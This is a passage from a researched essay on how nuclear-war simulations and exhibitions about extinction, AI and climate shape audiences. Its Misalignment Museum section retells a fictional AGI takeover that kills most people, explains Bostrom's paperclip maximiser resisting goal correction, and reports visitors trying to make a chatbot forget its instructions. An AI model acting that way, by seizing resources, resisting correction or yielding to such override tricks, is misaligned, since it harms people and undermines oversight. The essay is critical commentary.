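Weiner's interpretation is close to this. She thinks the people who switched wanted not to launch, but lacked the presence of mind to ask for an option that nobody had offered. Slovic and colleagues think people form their preferences in the moment, from whatever is in front of them. If they are right, the 20 people in the example had no settled wish that the menu overrode, and the longer menu shapes their answer just as the shorter one does. Weiner seems open to this view as well. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2025), she said in a lecture that a leader's preferences may be created on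 the spot.

How the death tolls compare may matter too. Paul Slovic, the former nuclear strike adviser Daniel Post and three colleagues ran surveys based on the Iran scenario. More people chose to kill 100,000 civilians when killing 2 million was also an option than when the only alternative was to refuse to strike. Marketers call this the decoy effect. A cinema sells a medium popcorn at nearly the price of a large one, mainly to make the large one look like a bargain. Their paper *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) argues that the biases that affect supermarket shoppers may also affect leaders' decisions about nuclear weapons.

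Something similar may happen in *The Nuclear Biscuit*, where killing 5 million people is the moderate choice, but the comparison is not exact. In the Iran surveys, the larger strike saved no more troops than the smaller one, so it was simply worse. The simulation's larger strikes destroy more targets, which some participants may have valued. The Iran surveys also asked about starting a nuclear war rather than responding to an attack, and respondents did not have to answer within minutes.

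That difference affects the remedy. NTI's *Risky Business* discusses requiring a president to consult a wide range of advisers before using nuclear weapons when there is no urgent deadline. This could help in a case like the Iran scenario, but not when the adviser is stuck in traffic and the missiles are already in the air. For that case, Weiner wants every briefing to include an option not to launch, presented as prominently as the strike options. Slovic and colleagues would add "pause and verify".

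The menu probably caused some of the launches, but we can't estimate how many from the survey experiments. Those experiments had no siren or general, which might make people stick to the listed options or ignore them. A direct test would add a fourth sheet of paper to the briefcase for half of the participants.

If the menu did raise the launch rate, the simulation would be weaker evidence of what people want, but that would not make it unrealistic. Real presidents also choose from options that military planners have prepared, and a president who has rarely rehearsed the decision may not think of refusing either. Borger reports that the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter took part in realistic drills.

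### Did it change the people who tried it?

The designers also wanted to influence policy. They first showed the simulation at the Munich Security Conference in February 2020. In January 2022 they took it to Congress, where members of both parties and more than 30 senior staff tried it, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*. Weiner hoped members would at least see the consequences of their choices about nuclear weapons.

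Some participants were clearly shaken. Richard Burt, who had negotiated arms reductions with the Soviet Union, said that people "come out a changed person". Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security quotes him on its page about the project, along with Ivo Daalder, a former ambassador to NATO, who said it showed how terrifying such a decision would be in real life. But both men endorsing the project knew the subject well, and Daalder seems to have taken the experience as confirmation that such a situation must never arise. We can't tell from their remarks whether a senator who had supported land-based missiles changed their mind.

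The research was designed to observe decisions in the simulation, not to answer that question, and the published descriptions mention no survey of participants' opinions before and after. Making the decision might teach people something they could not learn by watching others, such as how hard it is to think of refusing. It might also leave them feeling that nuclear war is nobody's fault and that nothing can be done, since everyone in the virtual room is trying to do an impossible job.

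The scenario has reached far more people through an eight-minute video based on it that the animation studio Kurzgesagt released in 2023, which had over 6.5 million views within six months. Viewers of the video make no decision, so comparing them with people who played the president could show whether making the decision adds anything to watching. The interviews that Weiner and Kütt deposited may reveal what participants thought they had learned when asked right after the experience, but there is no sign that anyone asked them again later.

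## Exhibitions about human extinction and artificial intelligence

Visitors to an exhibition have more freedom than participants in a simulation such as *The Nuclear Biscuit*. They can skip the labels, laugh, talk to a friend or leave after five minutes, so a curator controls the message less than a simulation's designer does. The organisers of *Ground Zero Earth* (Cambridge, 2019) argued that humanity could still avoid catastrophe. The Misalignment Museum (San Francisco, 2023) presented visitors with a story in which AI had already killed most people. One critic found little dread in *New Humans* (New York, 2026).

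Much less is known about how these exhibitions affected visitors than about how *The Day After* affected viewers. The evidence consists of curators' statements, reviews and a few remarks from visitors. Nobody appears to have surveyed people before and after they visited the first two exhibitions.

### Ground Zero Earth

Yasmine Rix, an independent curator, put on *Ground Zero Earth* from 15 February to 22 March 2019 with Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose research she had followed for three years. She told CRASSH (2019), the university's humanities research centre, that she wanted to avoid "anything overly fictional and fear mongering". Cambridge Network, in a piece also titled *Ground Zero Earth*, nevertheless advertised a "Black Mirror style" exhibition, a reference to the television series about technology going wrong.

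The exhibition's guide, CSER's *#groundzeroearth* (2019), starts from Bostrom's definition of existential risk. It covers natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but gives more space to man-made ones: nuclear war, extreme climate change, biotechnology, nanotechnology, automated weapons and AI.

"Ground zero" normally means the point on the ground nearest an explosion. The guide also uses it for the moment when it becomes too late to prevent a disaster, which for an existential risk is "game over". But the guide acknowledges that the phrase can mislead, because it suggests something sudden. Pollution or poverty could gradually build up to a catastrophe without any such moment. Some researchers call these slow dangers "boring apocalypses".

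The guide also denies that its subject is gloomy. It quotes CSER's co-director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joked that if the centre did its job nobody would know, because it would only have cut the chance of something from 5% to 0.005%. That would be a thousandfold reduction, but it would be hard to represent with an object in a gallery.

According to CSER's *Ground Zero Earth* (2019), the organisers asked five artists to explore the part humans play in existential risks. David Lisser made relics of the lab-grown meat industry, which barely existed, to trace its imagined rise and fall over the 21st century. Jillian Mayer's "Slumpies" are fibreglass sculptures that prop people up while they stare at their phones. While the price of Bitcoin was rising, Bob Bicknell-Knight printed a life raft for tiny blue people fleeing ordinary money. Olivia Domingos's clothing label, "Are You Ok Baby", prompts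 strangers to ask about each other's wellbeing, and Daniel Sean Kelly makes objects that suggest other realities.

As the organisers describe them, these works are closer to the boring apocalypses, and none shows a nuclear war, an engineered virus or an AI that escapes human control. Rix hung a lot of explanatory text and quotations beside them, and the argument about extinction seems to have depended on that text. A visitor who sat on a Slumpie looking at their phone and didn't read the text might have thought the show was about modern life.

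*Ground Zero Earth* presents catastrophe as avoidable, but mostly not by the visitor. Its guide says that individuals can achieve only so much, and that these risks need collective and often international measures. It asks which risks are worth taking and who should decide. It also raises the idea of escaping to Mars, and questions whether a species that sacrificed billions to save a wealthy few would be worth caring about. These are good questions, but a worried visitor would not learn what to do next. In Witte's terms, the guide offers a response that might work but gives readers little reason to think they can carry it out.

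Rix hoped to interest the general public, but the exhibition was in a university building and open mainly during working hours, which probably favoured students and academics. CSER's *Ground Zero Earth Overview* (2019), published after the show closed, names the funders, the panel speakers and a painting that Bostrom lent, but gives no visitor numbers and mentions no survey.

### The Misalignment Museum

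The Misalignment Museum opened in March 2023 in San Francisco's Mission District, about a mile from OpenAI's headquarters. The name refers to "misaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want. People in the street could read "Sorry for killing most of humanity" through the window. The museum's story is about an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn any task a person can. It seizes most of the world to get more computing power and kills nearly everyone, then regrets it and builds the museum as a memorial and an apology to the survivors.

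The curator, Audrey Kim, put the darker works on the lower floor and the more optimistic ones on the upper floor. The inscription from the gates of hell in Dante's *Inferno*, "Abandon all hope, ye who enter here", hung above the way down. Downstairs, a robotic arm wrote messages to humans. On a small screen, imitations of the film-maker Werner Herzog and the philosopher Slavoj Žižek held an endless conversation. The artist Giacomo Miceli made it to show how easily people can now fake a real voice. In Neil Mendoza's *Spambots*, Spam tins with tiny arms typed out a pig-themed version of *Brave New World*.

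Secret San Francisco (2023) advised visitors to take a selfie with the gates of hell and then go upstairs, where they found an interactive version of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* and a piano whose music came from the activity of a colony of bacteria. These works are charming, but they show much less of a good future than the lower floor shows of a bad one. Schubert and colleagues found that people thought extinction much worse after reading about a wonderful future that it would prevent, so showing more of a good future upstairs might have made the threat downstairs seem more serious.

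#### The paperclips

*Paperclip Embrace*, a sculpture of two people hugging, contains about 15,000 paperclips. It refers to a thought experiment that Bostrom published in 2003, similar to his earlier one about a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device. Suppose somebody tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible. Killing everyone would help it do this, although it has no hostility toward people, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms it could use to make more paperclips. It would also resist any attempt to give it a better goal, because that would mean fewer paperclips.

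The sculpture shows the victims in the thought experiment but doesn't explain the reasoning behind it, so a visitor who has never heard of it sees only an embrace made of paperclips. Its makers, the Pier Group, gave the hands extra fingers as a joke about AI image generators, which often got hands wrong at the time. Visitors could take home a free paperclip, which might have given them a reason to explain the idea to somebody else later, though we don't know whether anyone did.

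#### From the storyboard to the rooms

The museum's original storyboard, from 2022, had 19 steps and explained in much more detail how the disaster came about.

| Storyboard, 2022 | What visitors found in 2023 |
|---|---|
| The AI apologises for killing most of humanity | The apology on the wall |
| The first warning about the paperclip problem | *Paperclip Embrace* |
| "Heroes" try to reduce the risk by warning early | Some works celebrating them |
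| Companies ignore the warnings, and politicians act too slowly | No such display in press accounts |
| A company builds an AGI by accident, and it rapidly becomes more intelligent | No separate display in press accounts |
| People switch off computers and suffer as infrastructure fails | No such display in press accounts |
| The AI takes computers by force and tries to kill everyone | A summary in the museum's story |
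| The AI sees that killing people is unethical and improves the survivors' lives | The apology and the idea of a memorial |
| No hopeful section about AI today | An optimistic upper floor |

In the storyboard, people were to blame, including companies that ignored warnings and politicians who acted too slowly, but in the finished museum, as journalists described it, the blame falls on the machine. Kim put the show together in four months, so the change may only reflect which works she could get. Even so, it affects the framing, because the storyboard's account of human mistakes implied remedies, such as listening to early warnings. Visitors to the finished museum learned that something terrible might happen, but less about who could have stopped it.

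The apology also fits poorly with the paperclips. Bostrom argued, in a passage that USA Art News quotes, that "artificial intellects need not share our human motivational tendencies". A machine that cares only about paperclips would never be sorry, however intelligent it became. But in the storyboard, the AI becomes so intelligent that it recognises its own crime. Visitors could therefore leave with the comforting idea that a clever enough machine will turn out to be good, which is the assumption Bostrom was attacking.

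The disaster in the story is also not clearly existential. Some people survive, and whether humanity has lost its future depends on how much control the AI ever gives back.

#### What the curator wanted

Kim became interested in AI safety while working on self-driving cars. She told CNBC that it was "highly unlikely that AI will extract my atoms" to make paperclips, but that she could see many other destructive outcomes. She was not sure that anything like the museum's story could happen, and told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that "the future is not set". The story therefore presented as certain a catastrophe that its curator thought avoidable, and visitors had to work out that difference themselves.

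She hoped that people in the technology industry would think harder about the consequences of their work, and that everyone else would think more about issues such as digital privacy. She also said the goal was not to dictate an opinion. Yet on its website, quoted in Blooloop's *AI says ‘sorry’ for destroying humanity in new exhibition* (2023), the museum hoped to "build support" for measures to reduce the risk. This aim is mildly political, and the museum does not seem to have told visitors which measures to support.

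#### Jokes and the people who got them

Some of the jokes needed no explanation, such as the robot vacuum cleaners with brooms attached, a reference to the enchanted brooms in Disney's *Fantasia*. Others did, such as a bathtub full of pasta, which referred to a 2021 blog post about PASTA, its author's abbreviation for an AI that could automate science. CNBC's reporter called the references "dense" and "arcane" but noted that other visitors understood the bathtub.

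At the *Church of GPT*, visitors knelt at an altar and spoke to a chatbot that answered in a booming voice. When a reporter asked what to call it, it replied that its power was "not to be taken lightly". Two people behind the reporter then tried to make it forget its instructions, a well-known trick for getting chatbots to misbehave. The trick didn't work that time, though Niche Museums' *Misalignment Museum* (2023) recommends a similar one to make the machine talk like a pirate. Visitors were treating a supposedly all-powerful AI as a toy, but they were also learning how hard it can be to predict what will make a chatbot disobey, which is a small part of the problem the museum is about.

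The hundred tickets for the opening sold out within two days, and several of the visitors Mission Local interviewed there worked in technology. One of them, Paul McKellar, who has a master's degree in computer engineering, thought worrying about AI was reasonable but hard "because it's very far away". Another said, partly joking, that our species is just an incubator for the next intelligence. They may well have held these views before they arrived. The museum also got national coverage on CNBC and Fox News, so most people who heard of the apology probably never visited.

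#### What became of it

An anonymous donor paid for the Misalignment Museum's first run, and a venture capital firm, Factorial Funds, promised $250,000 on the day it opened. Kim wanted $2.5 million for a permanent home. After the museum closed in May 2023, some works went on private display in the Salesforce Tower. According to Chase Center's *Thrive City Announces Misalignment Museum Grand Opening* (2023), the museum reopened on 21 September, after a fundraiser with the musician Grimes, in a plaza beside the city's basketball arena.

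By February 2025 the Misalignment Museum had become the Misalignment AI Museum. Chase Center's *Misalignment Museum* advertises a three-day "Family Fun Zone" at the museum, with active video games on huge screens, followed by a closure from 17 February until dates to be announced. There is no sign that it has reopened. In September 2025, Axios' *Museum exhibit on AI prompts hard questions* (2025) referred to its San Francisco space in the past tense.

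The museum also changed how it described itself. In 2023 it wrote about AGI's "power for destruction and good" and about reducing risk. In 2025 it wrote about preserving AI technology, using AI as an artistic medium and reflecting on its possibilities, and no longer mentioned destruction. The reason is unclear. The museum needs a permanent home, and games may attract families and landlords more easily than exhibits about human extinction, but Kim may also have wanted a broader subject.

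The *Spambots*, typing tins that had been part of a fictional apology for the killing of humanity, were shown again in 2024 in an exhibition about natural and artificial systems at Science Gallery Melbourne. There they drew attention to pigs and, according to Pursuit's *The spambots are coming for your job, Aldous Huxley* (2024), raised questions about AI, art and animals.

### New Humans

The New Museum, a contemporary art museum in New York, reopened in 2026 with *New Humans: Memories of the Future*, a show of about 700 works that fills three floors, the lifts and the staircases. Ginsberg (2026) reviewed the show for the art magazine *Apollo* in *Me robot, you humane?* and found that it conveys more excitement than fear about machines and people becoming harder to tell apart.

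The exhibition begins with artists of the early 20th century, such as Marcel Duchamp, who painted a bride as an arrangement of tubes and pumps. Ginsberg found this history reassuring, because machines have threatened to replace us before. Opening this way also frames the risk, because past alarms that came to nothing make a new one easier to dismiss. But people who worry about extinction from AI think a machine more intelligent than any human would be unlike earlier ones, and the history of those machines cannot settle whether that is true.

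The show includes some darker work, such as Hito Steyerl's video *Mechanical Kurds*, about Kurdish workers who earn poverty wages labeling objects in drone images to train AI systems. But the route leads up to a "Hall of Robots", where a mechanical snake crosses a pink carpet and a giant jellyfish flies overhead. Albert Robida's 19th-century drawings of flying machines hang nearby. Ginsberg thought the drawings must once have been satirical, but in such a cheerful room could read them only as enthusiasm.

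*New Humans* includes work by hundreds of artists, and Ginsberg saw no preference for any one of their visions. The show presents the future as open, but visitors aren't asked to help choose it. Ginsberg compares it to a carnival where people go on whatever rides they like, and considers this honest, since nobody knows how things will turn out. But uncertainty about the future is also a reason to try to influence it, which a spectator with a "front-row seat" isn't doing. Ginsberg is only one critic, and other visitors may have found the snake frightening.

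### Sponsors and the picture of the future

Dataland, the artist Refik Anadol's museum of AI art in Los Angeles, planned to open on 20 June 2026 with an exhibition called *Machine Dreams: Rainforest*, according to Michigan Public's *New museum dedicated to AI promises an ethical approach* (2026). *'Machines are collaborators' at this new museum of AI art* (Veltman, 2026) describes it as an immersive museum where machines are partners in making art. Whoever funds it, a museum whose whole collection depends on AI has a reason to present the technology as a creative partner. A museum can also take great care to make AI art ethically without addressing whether AI could end humanity.

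Funding from AI companies may also influence exhibitions. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was the main sponsor of *Adventures in AI*, a 2025 exhibition at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. Museum officials told Axios that the company had no say in the content. The exhibition included unflattering material, such as a display of how much clean water each question to an AI model uses, and filing cabinets with empty folders for data that AI models lack. It also had a station where visitors could try Claude and its rival ChatGPT.

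That material is some evidence against direct control by the sponsor. But a sponsor can also influence exhibitions by choosing which ones to fund, and curators who hope for another grant may avoid subjects that would annoy it. Eric Dimond, the museum's senior director of exhibits, told Axios that AI is just a tool and that the real questions are about what people do with it. This view largely leaves out the fear that an AI might act against everyone's wishes, including its makers'. There is no evidence that the view came from the sponsor, and many people with no financial reason to hold it do so.

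Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. On this view, even a frightening exhibition could help the industry by making its products look immensely powerful.

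Ball's claim is too strong as history, since Bostrom published the paperclip idea twelve years before OpenAI existed, though this doesn't settle who spreads the idea today. Lennard's criticism fits the layout of the Misalignment Museum rather well, since the lower floor represents hell and the upper floor hope. It fits some of the works less well, because fake voices and automated spam were already harming people in 2023.

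Research groups that sponsor exhibitions can have a point of view, just as companies do. CSER helped to fund the exhibition *Ground Zero Earth*, and the University of Cambridge's listing for the opening panel, also titled *Ground Zero Earth*, describes the exhibition as "celebrating the work of CSER". A research group has less money at stake than an AI company, but it also benefits when people take its subject seriously.

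### A conversation or a science fiction film?

The best argument for these exhibitions is that extinction is hard to picture and awkward to discuss. Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded CSER, said risks to all of civilisation "can be hard to get your head around". In Euronews' *'Sorry for killing most of humanity'* (2023), Kim complained that discussion of AI safety had stayed within "niche intellectual circles on Twitter". A sculpture gives visitors something to talk about afterwards, and Dimond thinks this conversation is often the strongest part of an exhibit.

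Elsey and Moss suggested that some people leave AI off their list of extinction risks because they worry about looking silly. Humour, such as the joke with the Spam tins, might make it easier for visitors to mention the subject, but it may equally reinforce the idea that the subject is silly.

Film props in an exhibition about AI may lead people to think of the danger as fiction. The Misalignment Museum had videotapes of the *Terminator* films on a shelf, a painting from a *Matrix* film on a wall, and a fake Arnold Schwarzenegger as an exhibit. *The Day After Tomorrow* left its viewers slightly more worried about climate change but slightly less inclined to expect it, and an exhibition full of film props could easily have the same effect on how people see AI.

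CSER's guide raises a version of this objection. It notes that artists tend to exaggerate, and that old utopias and dystopias reveal more about the people who imagined them than about the future. It also quotes the philosopher Adrian Currie, who feared that the public or policymakers might take the science of existential risk too seriously and act rashly, or lose faith in it when predicted disasters did not happen. The guide responds that art should help people understand themselves and the present rather than try to predict the future. That is a sensible aim for an artist, but it makes success very hard to measure.

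The Exploratorium came closest to collecting visitors' opinions by inviting them to share their hopes and fears at the end of *Adventures in AI*. Both children and adults mentioned losing jobs and "machines gone wild". There is no count of these answers and no record of what visitors feared before they entered, so the answers cannot show how the exhibition affected their views.

A museum with a dark floor and a hopeful floor could test, at little cost, whether the order in which people visit them affects their views on AI. It could choose the order at random each day for several months. As visitors left, it could ask how worried they were about AI and, separately, how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Asking different visitors the same questions on their way in would provide a baseline without influencing the answers given on the way out.

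## Exhibitions that show visitors what they could do or choose

In the Misalignment Museum's story, visitors arrived after the catastrophe, too late to prevent it. Three recent projects about climate change give visitors a bigger part. SMASHfestUK, a science and arts festival in south-east London, made an adventure in which the audience responds to a wildfire in its own borough. A kiosk at the Yale Peabody Museum in Connecticut tells people how many of their neighbours share their concern. *In Other Worlds*, a 2026 exhibition at the Barbican Centre in London, led visitors through six imagined worlds and asked what kind of future they wanted. Only the kiosk has produced figures on what visitors did rather than what they said, and those figures are hard to interpret.

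### A wildfire in the local park

SMASHfestUK's early festivals told stories about an asteroid, a solar storm, a supervolcano and a flood. A later project began as "The End of the World Adventure", with an exaggerated, Hollywood-style disaster. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *About the End of the World Immersive Adventure* describes how the project became *Climate Crisis – WILDFIRE!* while the designers worked on it with community groups. Each group set the start of the story's fire in a park near its meeting place.

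The festival designs its shows with the people they are for, so the organisers expected the plot to change. They also wanted a "hyperlocal" story, and a fire in a familiar park suits that aim better than the end of the world. They report that the setting made the story feel personal to its young makers and its audiences. With a fire as the danger, the shows could also teach more, including how to spot hazards, tell types of fire apart and use an extinguisher.

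Weber had similarly proposed simulating the effects of warming on places people know and value. But a familiar place is not enough by itself. *The Day After* was set in real towns in Kansas and Missouri, but the only advice its farmers received was useless. *WILDFIRE!*, by contrast, gave its audience tasks that would help in a real fire.

Some of these tasks were collective. In December 2022, a youth theatre group aged 12 to 14 created an escape room with SMASHfestUK. According to Catford Tales' *Wildfire Escape Room*, the audience had to deal with a growing number of wildfires in Lewisham as the council, the police, the health service and the fire brigade. Individuals can achieve only so much against global risks, according to the guide to *Ground Zero Earth*. Playing these roles doesn't change that, but it shows people which institutions would have to act.

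The final version of the game ran at Lewisham Youth Theatre from 31 March to 16 June. The Royal Academy of Engineering reports that all participants enjoyed it, 58% called it "brilliant" and 76% "felt like an engineer" during and after it. These headline results don't include the number of participants or a comparison group. It is also unclear how many felt like engineers beforehand, and people who have just played an emergency team may say they did because playing the game encourages that answer.

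The question about engineers reflects the project's purpose. In *SMASHfestUK 'WILDFIRE!' 2022/23 Co-Design, development and Co-Production*, a post with photographs of the workshops, one of the festival's founders, writing as WynGriff, explains that researchers would study changes in participants' "STEM identity", roughly how far they see themselves as people who do science and engineering. The headline results therefore do not show whether participants became more worried about climate change or better informed about it.

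The figures on who came are more useful. About 49% of participants said they never attended engineering events. *SMASHfestUK*, an account of the project, reports that 71% of visitors under 16 at the earlier festivals were Black or of Black heritage, compared with 11% at the British Science Festival. Most of the exhibitions and films discussed earlier were not as successful at reaching people who would not normally come.

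However, making the disaster smaller also limits what visitors learn. Someone who has learned to use an extinguisher is better prepared for one consequence of a hotter climate but may be no closer to knowing how to limit the warming. In Witte's terms, the adventure could raise visitors' self-efficacy for fighting fires but not for limiting climate change. The same approach would be harder to apply to nuclear war, where a local fire brigade could do much less.

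### How many other people are worried

Sitara Systems, which designed the Peabody kiosk, reasoned that people who already worry about climate change don't need more data about it. They want to know what they can do, but may hold back because they think they are in a minority. In an article for the American Alliance of Museums, the firm describes how it tried to correct this misperception.

The main evidence for such a gap comes from Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. They asked 6,119 American adults to estimate what percentage of the country was worried about climate change and what percentage supported particular policies, then compared the guesses with national polls from the same year.

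| Opinion | Americans who held it | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, returned to the public through tax breaks | 67% | 37% |
| Support building wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79% and 88% of people guessed too low, depending on the question. The survey used the same policy descriptions as the national polls, and the same company collected both sets of answers. Flattering wording might have raised real support, but it should have raised the guesses too, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

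Ignorance alone doesn't explain the low guesses either. Many people who had no idea answered 50%, which would pull the average down towards 50%, but the averages were all well below that. A second cluster of guesses was around 25%. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, but the Democrats' average guesses were also below half. People were no better at judging opinion in their own state than in the whole country.

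Sparkman and colleagues offer three explanations for the error, all of which they call preliminary. People may assume that others think as they do, which would explain why conservatives guess lowest. They may judge the country by the people around them, so those in conservative places guess lower. They may also get a distorted picture from the news, which for years gave climate change deniers too much time. The evidence comes from a single survey, which shows who guesses lowest but not why. Our World in Data notes that people also underestimate how happy others are, so part of the error may come from a general habit of thinking less well of others than of oneself.

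The gap can discourage action because people often look at how others react to judge whether a slow or complicated problem is dangerous. If few people around them mention climate change, they conclude that few are worried. They then keep quiet to avoid seeming odd, and their silence misleads the next person. Scientific American's *Climate Change Actions Are Far More Popular Than People in U.S. Realize* describes this as collective self-silencing.

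Suppose 66 people in a town of 100 are worried about climate change, and each would go to a public meeting only if they thought at least half the town was worried too. If they all guess that 43 people are worried, nobody goes. If they learn the true figure, all 66 go, although nobody has become more worried. Real people have different thresholds, and many would stay at home anyway because they are busy or doubt that a meeting would help. But the example shows why correcting people's guesses about each other might lead them to act when another fact about the climate would not.

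#### What the kiosk does

The kiosk stands in a gallery about the history of life, so it begins with how past climate changes affected living things. It then covers heat and heavy storms in New Haven today. The designers paired each local problem, such as invasive species or strain on the power grid, with an advocacy group working on it.

At the kiosk, visitors answer four standard questions that sort them into one of six groups, from "dismissive" to "alarmed". They also guess what percentage of the local community is worried about global warming, and say how willing they would be to join a campaign to persuade elected officials to act. The kiosk shows them the real survey figures for New Haven County. At the end, they can scan QR codes for the advocacy groups' websites.

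From January to August 2025 the designers compared two versions. In one, visitors learned about the perception gap before they were asked about joining a campaign, and in the other they learned about it afterwards. The two groups said they were about equally willing to join, but visitors who learned about the gap first were more than 2.5 times as likely to scan a code.

The designers call that difference statistically significant, but they do not report how many people used the kiosk or scanned a code, and the ratio alone is not enough to check the claim. If 4 out of 200 visitors in one group scanned a code and 10 out of 200 did in the other, the ratio would be 2.5, and the difference could easily be due to chance. With 40 and 100 scans in groups of 2,000, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

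Even if the difference is real, the information may not have caused it. Both groups had seen the county's figures by the time they reached the codes, but the more active group answered the question about joining a campaign after seeing the figures rather than before, closer to the moment when they could scan. Someone who has just said they would help may scan a code to be consistent. The designers acknowledge that they had no control group, and in mid-August 2025 they began collecting answers from visitors who never learn about the gap.

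The first phase did include a fair comparison for one outcome. The second group said how willing they were to join a campaign before they learned about the gap, so they served as a control group for that question. Their answers were similar to those of people who had already learned about it. Correcting the gap therefore had no clear effect on what visitors said they would do, which makes its supposed effect on what they did more surprising. Stated willingness may already have been high. In this audience, 81% were concerned or alarmed about climate change, compared with 54% nationally, and nobody fell into the "disengaged" group.

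Such an audience suits this exhibition rather well, because the designers wanted to move people who were already worried, though it would leave most exhibitions with few people to persuade. A more serious limit is that about 20% of visitors had little to correct, because they had already put public support for climate measures between 50% and 75%, which the designers counted as accurate.

Scanning a QR code takes seconds and may only mean that a visitor is curious, but it is a better measure of action than a promise on a questionnaire. The makers of *On the Morning You Wake* used a similar measure by counting phone numbers.

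One reader who commented on the designers' article disliked the idea of trying to "shift" visitors' perspectives, and thought it would make a museum look biased. The kiosk's central message is a survey result, which is a fairly good defence against the charge of bias. Its links to advocacy groups are harder to defend because they invite visitors to join one side of a political argument.

The Climate Museum in New York taught visitors the same lesson. *Communicating about the end of fossil fuel in a museum setting* reports that one of the main themes visitors learned about and planned to share was how many others are concerned about climate change. According to the museum, researchers used online surveys and interviews between October 2023 and April 2024 to study people's beliefs on arrival and after they left. Visitors became more determined to speak about climate change and more confident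 in doing so, as one would expect if the perception gap had kept them quiet. But the museum also taught them about social inequality and deception by the fossil fuel industry, so the increase in confidence may have had other causes.

Museums that want to copy this approach for another risk should first check whether people underestimate or overestimate how many others share their concern. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, Americans slightly overestimated how many others expected extinction from AI, so telling worried people the true figure might have made them feel more alone.

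### Six worlds at the Barbican

Liam Young, who trained as an architect and makes films about imaginary places, created *In Other Worlds* with a large group of writers, actors and scientists. It ran from 21 May to 6 September 2026 and filled an entrance, a gallery and a car park. Metalocus describes six works:

- *World Machine* (2026) imagines that AI's demand for computing power has turned the planet into a supercomputer, powered by enormous wind and solar farms.
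- *After the End* (2024), written with the Aboriginal actor and activist Natasha Wanganeen, is a time-lapse of 50,000 years in Australia. It passes through colonisation and mining to a future in which displaced communities return to their land.
- *Planet City* (2021) puts all ten billion people into one extremely dense city so that the rest of the Earth can return to wilderness.
- *The Great Endeavour* (2023) shows the machinery that people would need to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.
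- *Future Present*, on seven screens in the car park, documents renewable energy and farming sites that already exist.
- *Emissary* (2024), made with NASA engineers, follows a spacecraft that carries the last record of everything humanity has achieved.

Costumes, models and recorded stories surrounded the films. In one story, read by the actor Richard Ayoade, residents of Planet City leave it for a rare trip into nature and end up in the Serengeti. In another, an engineer working on a spacecraft secretly replaces a poet's recorded mind with his girlfriend's but forgets to switch on her sleep mode, which leaves her awake for hundreds of thousands of years.

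Luke Kemp, who heads the Barbican's immersive programme, explained the reasons for the exhibition in Remix Reality's *How Barbican’s “In Other Worlds” Uses Immersion to Reframe Climate Future* (2026). He thought climate anxiety was widespread "but often abstract", and wanted people to feel possible futures as well as understand them. He said the exhibition was "not about solutions", because settling on a single way forward can limit how people think about the future. He described its worlds as proposals, and the exhibition as a place to rehearse different futures and ask whether anyone would want to live in them.

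Kemp also explained that the work used no headsets because they cut people off from those around them, which seemed wrong for a work about what people do together. Visitors to *On the Morning You Wake* felt no more connected to the Hawaiians in the documentary when they wore a headset than when they watched on a tablet. That result concerns connection to people on screen rather than to other visitors, and it doesn't show that a shared room would do better, but it gives no reason to think the Barbican lost much by leaving headsets out.

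Young argues that the necessary technology already exists. At a preview reported in Shortlist's *Crises of the imagination*, he said that the crises we face are no longer crises of technology but "crises of the imagination". His evidence was the car park films. They show that individual wind farms and carbon removal plants can work, but the difficulty is building enough of them. By Shortlist's account, cancelling out current emissions would take a carbon capture machine the size of a small town for every oil rig and refinery. Imagination may help to win support for that, but somebody would still have to pay for it. Young also counts politics and prejudice among the obstacles.

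#### Choosing without changing anything

The exhibition offered a much weaker kind of choice than *The Nuclear Biscuit*, where the player had to pick a response to an attack. Teo's *In Other Worlds*, a listing for venues that might host the show on tour, says "you become the player". But Kemp said interactivity here meant "the act of being in the world". Visitors could form an opinion about Planet City, but their preferences changed nothing in the exhibition. The listing also calls the redesigned planets "radically optimistic", a stronger endorsement than Kemp's "proposals".

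Critics disagreed about which futures they were supposed to want. Paghdar and Ahuja (2026), in *On planetary speculation as shared cultural infrastructure*, saw some hope in *World Machine*, where renewable energy and data centres might coexist. Screen Mayhem's *Hopeful Dystopia at The Barbican* called the same room a tragic end point in a world corrupted to its core. City AM's *In Other Worlds at the Barbican* concluded that the show as a whole depicted a future "we would all do well to avoid", while The Reviews Hub found both hope and despair in it.

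Kemp wanted such disagreement, since he asked visitors to live with the complexity rather than resolve it. If he had aimed to build support for a policy, the disagreement would have been a failure, because a frame with several competing remedies lets people take away whichever one they already preferred, or none.

Several critics still took away the broad message that humanity can shape its future. Shortlist's editor first felt doom but left thinking that the future, though damaged, was "still ours to shape". In *Liam Young*, a four-star review for *Time Out*, Lukowski thought Planet City an insane idea but agreed that humanity's survival was in its own hands. But he doubted that this was a sophisticated point or that an exhibition made it better than a book or film would. City AM's critic found the car park section heavy-handed because the environmental message was already obvious. Screen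 Mayhem's critic thought those last rooms were the most urgent part because they connected the fiction to work people are doing now.

These reactions come from professional reviewers. People with little interest in climate change may react quite differently, and the standard ticket price of £19 or £20.50 may have kept many of them away.

### Whose future is it?

Changeist, a consultancy that helps institutions design exhibitions about the future, argues in *Design for the Pull of the Future* that most of these exhibitions share a basic fault: the institution "pushes" its own vision outward and the visitor only receives it. People who already feel that others are deciding their future for them are briefly moved or entertained, then leave with that feeling confirmed.

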